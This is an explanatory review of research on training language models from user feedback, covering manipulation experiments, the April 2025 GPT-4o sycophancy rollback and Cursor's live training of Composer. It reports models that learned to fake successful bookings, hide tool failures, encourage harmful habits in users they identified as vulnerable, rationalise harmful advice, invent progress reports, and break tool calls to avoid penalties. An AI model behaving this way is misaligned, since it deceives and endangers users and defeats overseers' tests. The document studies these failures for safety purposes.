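The four specialised simulators scored poorly on the User-Sim Index, from 46.5 to 66.9. UserLM-8B scored 61.7, although it was trained with the same method that gave Suh and colleagues their better assistant. Prompted models looked more like people, which is surprising if fine-tuning makes simulated users more realistic.

The task probably explains much of this. UserLM trained with only a vague summary of each user's goal, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of exact instructions and reveal them at the right time. Suh and colleagues expected their own fine-tuned simulator to struggle on τ-bench for this reason, and because customer-service conversations differ from open-ended chat.

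UserLM's separate scores fit this explanation. It scored 80.0 for its reactions to errors, the third-highest of the 31 simulators, but only 50.8 for how it gave information, the second-lowest. It put almost twice as many order numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor instruction-following, not their realism. UserLM's small size alone doesn't explain its low score, since Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 68.7.

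The two studies also measured different things. The index measures how closely a simulator matches people's average behaviour and survey answers. UserLM did worse on the survey than every general-purpose model, but that would not have mattered in Suh and colleagues' training, because separate judges supplied the reward. A simulator can also be useful for training without matching the averages if it exposes the policy to difficulties it will meet with people.

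Later work suggests that a fine-tuned simulator can also score well on the index. The *MIMESIS* simulator was trained on human conversations and then on customer-support scenarios, with rewards for behaviour such as leaving a question unanswered while staying consistent with the customer's records. It scored higher on the User-Sim Index than the leading commercial models. An agent trained with it averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Neither agent was tested with people.

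Data from the right setting also helped in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026), which used records of 31,865 online shopping sessions, but accuracy remained low. Prompted models predicted a shopper's next action correctly 11.9% of the time, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did so 17.3% of the time.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a simulator on real customer-service conversations, train one agent with it and another with a prompted simulator, and compare the two agents with new customers. Zhou and colleagues chose not to train a simulator on their own 495 conversations, because they could then no longer use those conversations to test it fairly.

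## How training on simulated approval produced manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that learned to tell customers that failed bookings had gone through. Its only reward was approval from simulated users, which stood in for the thumbs up and thumbs down that real users click. Companies have reason to train on those clicks because they cost nothing to collect and show what customers like.

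Williams and colleagues call feedback *gameable* if a system can get a positive response by harmful means. A customer who can't see that a booking has failed gives gameable feedback, and so does someone who wants permission to start drinking again.

### The training loop

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Each round had four steps:

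1. The model talks to simulated users in 160 new situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 of these in advance, so that the model never met the same one twice.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The 10 conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs up and the 10 with the lowest as thumbs down. The other 140 play no part in training.
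4. The model is updated on those 20 conversations, and the next round begins with the new version.

The update uses *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO). DPO, which CollabLLM used, needs pairs of replies, but a user who clicks thumbs up has usually seen only one. KTO accepts single replies labelled good or bad, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Williams and colleagues got similar results from a method that only imitates the best conversations, although it learned more slowly and less reliably. They therefore attribute the results to the feedback rather than to KTO.

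The simulated clicks carry more information than real ones. The rating model assigns a probability $p(k)$ to each possible rating $k$, and the reward is the average:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k).$$

If the rating model assigns 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is the expected rating, 7.4. Every conversation gets a finely graded score, so a slightly more flattering reply can rank higher. Real users click to give feedback only occasionally, and most would never notice such a small difference.

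### What the model learned in four settings

At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To invent a success, talk the user out of booking, or ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong |
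| Advice on a risky act | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of its advice on risky acts and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

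In one booking conversation, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. The ticket search fails. The original model mentions a technical problem and offers to try again. The trained model invents a pass for three of the festival days at $50 and asks whether to book it.

In another conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the new organ. The trained model suggests taking a break. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling wonderful, and the model congratulates them. The conversation ends there, so the reward can't reflect what happens to the organ later. Looking ahead to the end of a conversation, as CollabLLM does, would not help when the harm comes afterwards.

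In these conversations, the model replied only once in the therapy and politics settings and twice in the other two. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They expect better multi-turn methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but untested here.

### Why it pays to target a few users

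Therapy clients are unlikely to all reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in that setting into two groups. Vulnerable users wanted approval for the harmful habit, while the others wanted the chatbot to discourage it. The model also received notes about each user, similar to a commercial assistant's memory feature. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

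Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else appropriately. In one comparison, Mateo, a restaurant owner, asks for help with his temper, which is damaging his marriage. The model praises his courage and offers to look for the causes. When the notes instead describe Mateo as believing the chatbot is infallible, the model answers the same message by telling him to assert his dominance over his wife and staff.

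Some invented numbers show why training leads here. Suppose a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.6 and lowers anyone else's by 0.6. Compared with being harmless to everyone, the average rating changes as follows:

- harmful replies to all users: $0.02 \times 0.6 - 0.98 \times 0.6 = -0.576$
- harmful replies to vulnerable users only: $0.02 \times 0.6 = +0.012$

If the model treated all users alike, training would discourage the harmful reply, because 98% of users dislike it. Once the model can tell users apart, it gets the highest average rating by giving the harmful reply only to the other 2%. A developer watching the average rating would see it rise by about a hundredth of a point.

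The model can learn from this small average gain because the selection step amplifies it. A batch of 160 conversations would include about three with vulnerable users. If all three earned top ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ten positive examples.

The model also has to recognise these users reliably. With the same invented numbers, a harmful reply to someone who has probability $p$ of being vulnerable changes the expected rating by

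$$0.6p - 0.6(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.6,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 50%. Starting from 2%, a clue would have to be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. The notes met this standard easily because they described the two groups in different terms.

Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues, but only with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the only difference in the notes was whether users liked red or blue. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. When the messages contained few clues, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but succeeded in two.

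In the hardest version, both groups started with identical notes and messages, so the model could identify vulnerable users only from how they continued the conversation. Williams and colleagues found that 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. In the invented example, this behaviour would raise the average rating by 0.165 if half the users were vulnerable. If only 2% were, it would lower the average by 0.109, because many more users who weren't vulnerable would receive harmful replies. Training would then have to make the model more selective or discourage harmful replies to everyone. The experiment with 2% vulnerable users therefore shows what can happen when vulnerability is easy to detect, but the experiments don't establish how subtle the signs can be before targeting stops raising the average rating.

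### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the manipulation by mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human preferences about harmless replies. This helped only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the selected conversations and remove the harmful ones before each update. They tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked well in every setting.

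In the booking setting, the filter changed the form of the deception. It could stop the model from inventing successful bookings, but the simulated user still disliked hearing about errors. In the film festival conversation, the model trained with a filter agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a short film or a trailer before committing to a pass. It never mentions the failed search. A customer would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that this advice hid an error. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) compared the process to whack-a-mole.

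The filter failed for two reasons. In booking and advice, it often missed subtle steering. In therapy and politics, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline ones that remained. This probably happened because filtering didn't change how the rating model scored replies. It still gave higher scores to the more encouraging of two acceptable replies, so each update made the policy slightly more encouraging.

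### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, where lower scores are better. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's factual answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it.

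| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

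The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than the original model. The tests contain no notes about gullible users, so nothing in them triggers the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular cue. People usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour came from ordinary training.

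Safety data improved all three test scores but didn't fix the behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the tests would have concluded that the data had worked. Checking replies to the kinds of users seen in training would catch more of this behaviour, at least where the harm is obvious. An outside tester without the training conversations can't easily do this.

### How the model justified its replies

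Williams and colleagues then asked the trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. Its reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one attempt it reasoned that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the notes and concluded that he would die without the drug. The model occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's dependence, but it claimed to be helping much more often.

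This is weak evidence about what caused the replies, because the instructions pressed the model to keep explaining the motives behind its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. It still suggests that asking a model to think first won't necessarily stop it from giving harmful advice. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) finds similar rationalisation in models that reasoned throughout their training.

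### Were the users built to produce this result?

An obvious objection is that the simulated users were designed to reward bad replies. In the overspending conversations, for example, the rating model's instructions stated that a vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, so it is unsurprising that a chatbot trained on those ratings learned to do so.

Other parts of the design also contributed to the manipulation. In the advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues accept is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the tool failed every time, and the model's instructions said that users would not know about an error unless the model told them. They also forbade giving ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search, so inventing a booking broke a clear rule. Saying nothing about the error was closer to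 what the instructions suggested.

Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users don't have to be typical. If a small minority of real people reward harmful replies and a system can identify them, there is an incentive to target them. This answers the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users, but it leaves open how often vulnerable people click thumbs up on bad advice. They may also do so less consistently than a program with fixed instructions, since someone who welcomes encouragement to gamble one evening may be angry about it the next morning.

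There is some evidence that a vulnerable minority exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found people who treated the assistant as an authority and apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with the potential to undermine people's control over their own lives became more common over time. The reasons are uncertain, and the study doesn't show that training on user feedback caused the increase.

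Williams and colleagues did not test their models on people, partly because doing so would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a separate study, by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The model had no prior information about those evaluators, whereas an assistant with a memory has a lot of information about its users and could adapt to each of them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up data from real users, is a more direct comparison.

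### A replication with 11 models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four settings, leaving out booking, with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It made half the users vulnerable and replaced KTO with GRPO, which compared five replies to each message. For each model, it measured how much more harmful the replies were to vulnerable users than to the others.

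A larger model was not consistently safer. The correlations below compare the ranking of models by size with their ranking by this harm gap:

| Setting | Correlation between size and harm gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | $-0.84$ |
| Advice on risky acts | $+0.81$ |
| Politics | $+0.72$ |

Larger models were less harmful in the therapy setting but more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the clear link between size and harm. The correlation came close to the one for therapy only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and stopped vulnerable and other users from writing in different styles. Larger models seem better both at acting on an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable and at noticing that someone wants approval and supplying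 it.

Safety training also limited the harm. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size were much less harmful. GRPO can reinforce only replies that a model produces, so a model that rarely encourages drug use gives it little harmful behaviour to reinforce. The original KTO method searched 160 conversations for the most extreme ratings, which made a rare harmful reply more likely to enter training. However, it was hard to judge in advance how well safety training would protect a model. Three models in the Qwen family began training with no harm gap, and one of them finished with a larger gap than the family's two smallest models.

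Most existing safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the results well for advice but not for therapy. A test that helps a developer screen models for one product could therefore be of little use for another.

The replication partly answers the objection that the reward forced the models to misbehave. In therapy conversations, the larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful. Asking the user a question also raised the rating in both the therapy and advice settings. A model can therefore earn a satisfaction-based reward by behaving well, and one with a strong enough tendency to do so may learn this before it learns to misbehave.

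The users were again simulated. Three of the researchers scored 150 replies to check the model judge, and agreed with it about as well as with one another. The judge tended to rate therapy and advice replies as less harmful than the researchers did, so it is more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe.

Other remedies have not yet been tested in this setting. Eshuijs and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that did not involve users' ratings but limited the wider misbehaviour caused by reward hacking. Two of its successful methods were more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it is less likely to generalise from the exploit to other misbehaviour. After Carroll's talk, a listener suggested training a model to recognise vulnerable users and excluding their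 feedback. This would remove the reward for harming them, but it depends on the developer recognising those users at least as well as the policy does. The assistant would also learn nothing from the people it was most likely to harm, including when they objected.

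## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Part of its training reward came from real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues had earlier trained a model on simulated feedback of this kind, and it learned to manipulate people. The new GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April.

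OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and explained briefly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is fuller and describes the training and the launch checks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

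| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback. Late on Sunday it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
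| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its fuller account |

### How an added reward can reverse what a model learns

OpenAI trains its model updates with several weighted rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine the promising ones. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

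An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the totals are

- honest: $0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$
- flattering: $0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$

The two replies score the same overall when $w$ is one third. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher overall, although the honest one still gets a higher main reward by the same margin.

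Changes that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward keeps a weight of 1 and the engineers add users' ratings with a weight of 0.3. The honest reply still scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.87. If they then make a second change that favours flattery by the same amount, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.14 to 1.10, and testing each change alone would not reveal this.

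Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a difference in reward turns into a difference in behaviour. With a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the total reward for reply $y$ and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the original model chooses the flattering reply 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 30:

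| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply's reward | Flattering reply's reward | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1% |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 69% |

With weak optimisation, sycophancy generally grows when replies that agree with a mistaken user receive higher average rewards than replies that correct them. With strong optimisation, a few flattering replies with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy, even if the average flattering reply scores badly. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments. They propose reducing the reward for agreement by just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the last row of the table, a deduction of 0.1 would return the model to 10%. The developer would have to recognise when a user is mistaken, which is hard when the question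 is whether to leave a job or a marriage.

### A real test of three weights

OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but Meta has tested different ones on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but they differed in the weight on a third reward, a prediction of whether a user would put a heart on the reply. Users do this on about 0.1% of messages. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

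| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest weight produced about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages but a much lower helpfulness score from Meta's reward model. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. The model therefore started saying goodbye, and the version with the largest weight did so turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

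Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and they applied each reward to a separate set of prompts, so their weights aren't directly comparable to those in the invented example. But they trained the three versions identically except for the weight, so their results are much better evidence of its effect than anything OpenAI has released. The results also suggest that the kind of drift depends on the signal. Training on hearts made Meta's model end conversations too soon, whereas employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the new GPT-4o was too prone to prolong them.

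### How much of the explanation is established

OpenAI confirms that it added the thumbs reward, but it is less certain what caused the problem. Its "early assessment" is that the individual changes may have combined to cause it, and it says users' feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

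Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. However, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. A reward introduced in April can't explain how the March version behaved. In its first account, OpenAI mentions that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so earlier feedback may have contributed, but so may other parts of the process.

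### Why the launch checks did not stop the update

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, covered mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company's researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

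The next check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the developer compares their behaviour with other users'. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. According to four employees who spoke to The New York Times, users in the test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

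The A/B test probably measured those preferences correctly. But part of the training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the test checked whether users were pleased. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but gave little information about its side effects.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, show how such a test can favour a harmful model. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial assistants did, and the other was made less sycophantic. People who used the sycophantic version:

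- rated its replies about 9% higher in quality
- trusted it more and were more willing to use it again
- felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale
- were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point

An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would detect the first two effects and miss the others. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after a single conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects last. It does suggest that asking people whether they want to come back is not an independent check on flattery.

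OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too quick to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss sycophancy.

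OpenAI had to choose between a few testers' impressions and favourable results from the A/B test. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The impressions were more useful because the testers were judging the model's behaviour, not just deciding whether they enjoyed it.

### Complaints after the launch

Users' feedback helped cause the drift and then, in the A/B test, made it look like an improvement. After the launch, users exposed the drift by complaining publicly that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

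Several things could explain why testers liked a model that so many people later mocked. A favourable average can hide a minority who strongly object, and the people who complain online are not typical users. Flattery may also be easier to recognise when thousands of others are posting the same compliments. A thumbs up records a person's reaction to one reply, whereas in a written complaint a user can describe a pattern and explain what is wrong with it.

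Complaints are still an unreliable way to detect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. One person, writing as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirming style as a legitimate technique. The people most affected may also be the most enthusiastic. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders received emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Any system that counted satisfied users would have recorded those conversations as successes.

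The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not limited to the April update, which was live for only a few days. A list of cases also can't show how often sycophancy was the cause.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates. For training, it said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

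The clearest evidence of improvement concerns sycophancy tests. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new models with the most recent GPT-4o:

| Model | Sycophancy score on prepared conversations (lower is better) | Change in sycophancy among real users |
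|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main version | 0.052 | −69% (free), −75% (paid) |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

Because OpenAI trained the models on a sycophancy score, a better result on a similar test could partly reflect the models learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. The figures for real users are more convincing, since they come from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests and show a reduction close to the 64% fall on the prepared conversations. Measuring sycophancy directly is also a better use of an A/B test than measuring whether users are happy. OpenAI described the figures as preliminary and did not say how common sycophancy was initially.

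The edit on Sunday night was a stopgap because, as the system card also notes, changing a system prompt affects a model's replies less than changing its training does.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. However, GPT-5 still failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

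OpenAI added launch tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, and reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80%. By May 2026, it was using simulated users who adapt to the model's replies and try to draw out bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results similar to the previous model's on these tests, and no increase in undesirable responses during experiments with real users. But its safety tests don't score sycophancy separately, so they can't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

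There is much less evidence about long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gives no details or results. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but Cheng and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that it is. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. A model trained to keep users could therefore have many of the same faults as one trained on hearts. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is hard to predict from individual replies.

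Commercial pressure can have the same effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Sycophancy remains a problem well beyond OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 assistants from several developers 2,000 posts about disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the assistants told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which training on human preferences and similar methods increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*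 (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when they worked as agents, revising their work in response to feedback, than when they gave a single reply. Tests of single replies may therefore underestimate sycophancy in long conversations.

OpenAI has also tried using people's reactions only to find a model's faults. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search past conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged, then look for something the assistant had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. Because users' moods only guide the search, the method doesn't reward the assistant for cheering them up. It is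 less suited to catching flattery, because a flattered user has no reason to become upset until the advice goes wrong, which may be long after the conversation ends.

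## Learning from users after release

OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing its GPT-4o update. In that time, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, could release about 19 new versions of its coding assistant, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how this works and two ways it went wrong.

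The assistant, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Most of its training still uses simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes practice sessions that closely copy the real editor and use the same tools. Cursor also trains Composer on real users because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

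### A new version every five hours

Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
2. Its software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. The training program updates all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
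5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the next round begins.

The company hasn't published the reward formula, but part of it depends on the edits that Composer makes.

The speed matters because a policy-gradient update is only correct for data that the current policy produced. Suppose last week's version filled its code with comments that users deleted, and today's version writes few. Training on last week's logs would keep reducing the number of comments, possibly until useful ones disappeared too. Jackson and colleagues add that even fresh user reactions are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch.

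Meta has directly tested the value of fresh data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained two copies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier ones. In an A/B test, average engagement per user was 10.6% higher with the first copy.

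Reward models also become less accurate on newer data. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024. It correctly predicted which of two replies an annotator would prefer in 61% of cases from the latest batch in that period, but in only 51% of cases from a December batch, which is close to chance. A model trained on all the data up to November reached 55% on the December batch, and adding the December data to its training raised this to 67%.

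### What Cursor measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These are small improvements, apart from the one in speed. If 10% of replies drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, and the change is relative, about 9.7% would afterwards. Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't tell how much of this is chance.

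The first two measures are also proxies. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody read it carefully. A security flaw may stay there for months, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Unlike the therapy clients in the manipulation experiments, programmers can run the code and see whether it works. This should make their reactions harder to game, at least for errors that show up quickly.

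### Two ways of avoiding a bad score

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

In a made-up example, a success earns 1, a failure earns $-1$ and the chance of success is 30%. A real attempt is then worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, while a broken call earns 0, so the model is better off breaking the call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn $-1$, which is worse than the average for a real attempt. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

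In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured editing over asking. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor saw the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised. CollabLLM had to reward interactivity to get an assistant to ask more questions, while Composer asked far too many because of a gap in its reward.

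Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, while real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each hack in effect produces a bug report. This is partly right, but finding the second hack required someone to think of plotting editing rates. Users are also unlikely to report something they enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed.

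Releasing so often also means that small declines can add up even though each version passes its tests. Suppose every release cut the rate of editing by 0.5%, too little to count as a significant decline. With one release every five hours, or about 34 a week, the rate would fall by 16% in a week. To catch this, a developer has to compare new versions with a fixed older one as well as with the previous release.

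### The reward for staying silent

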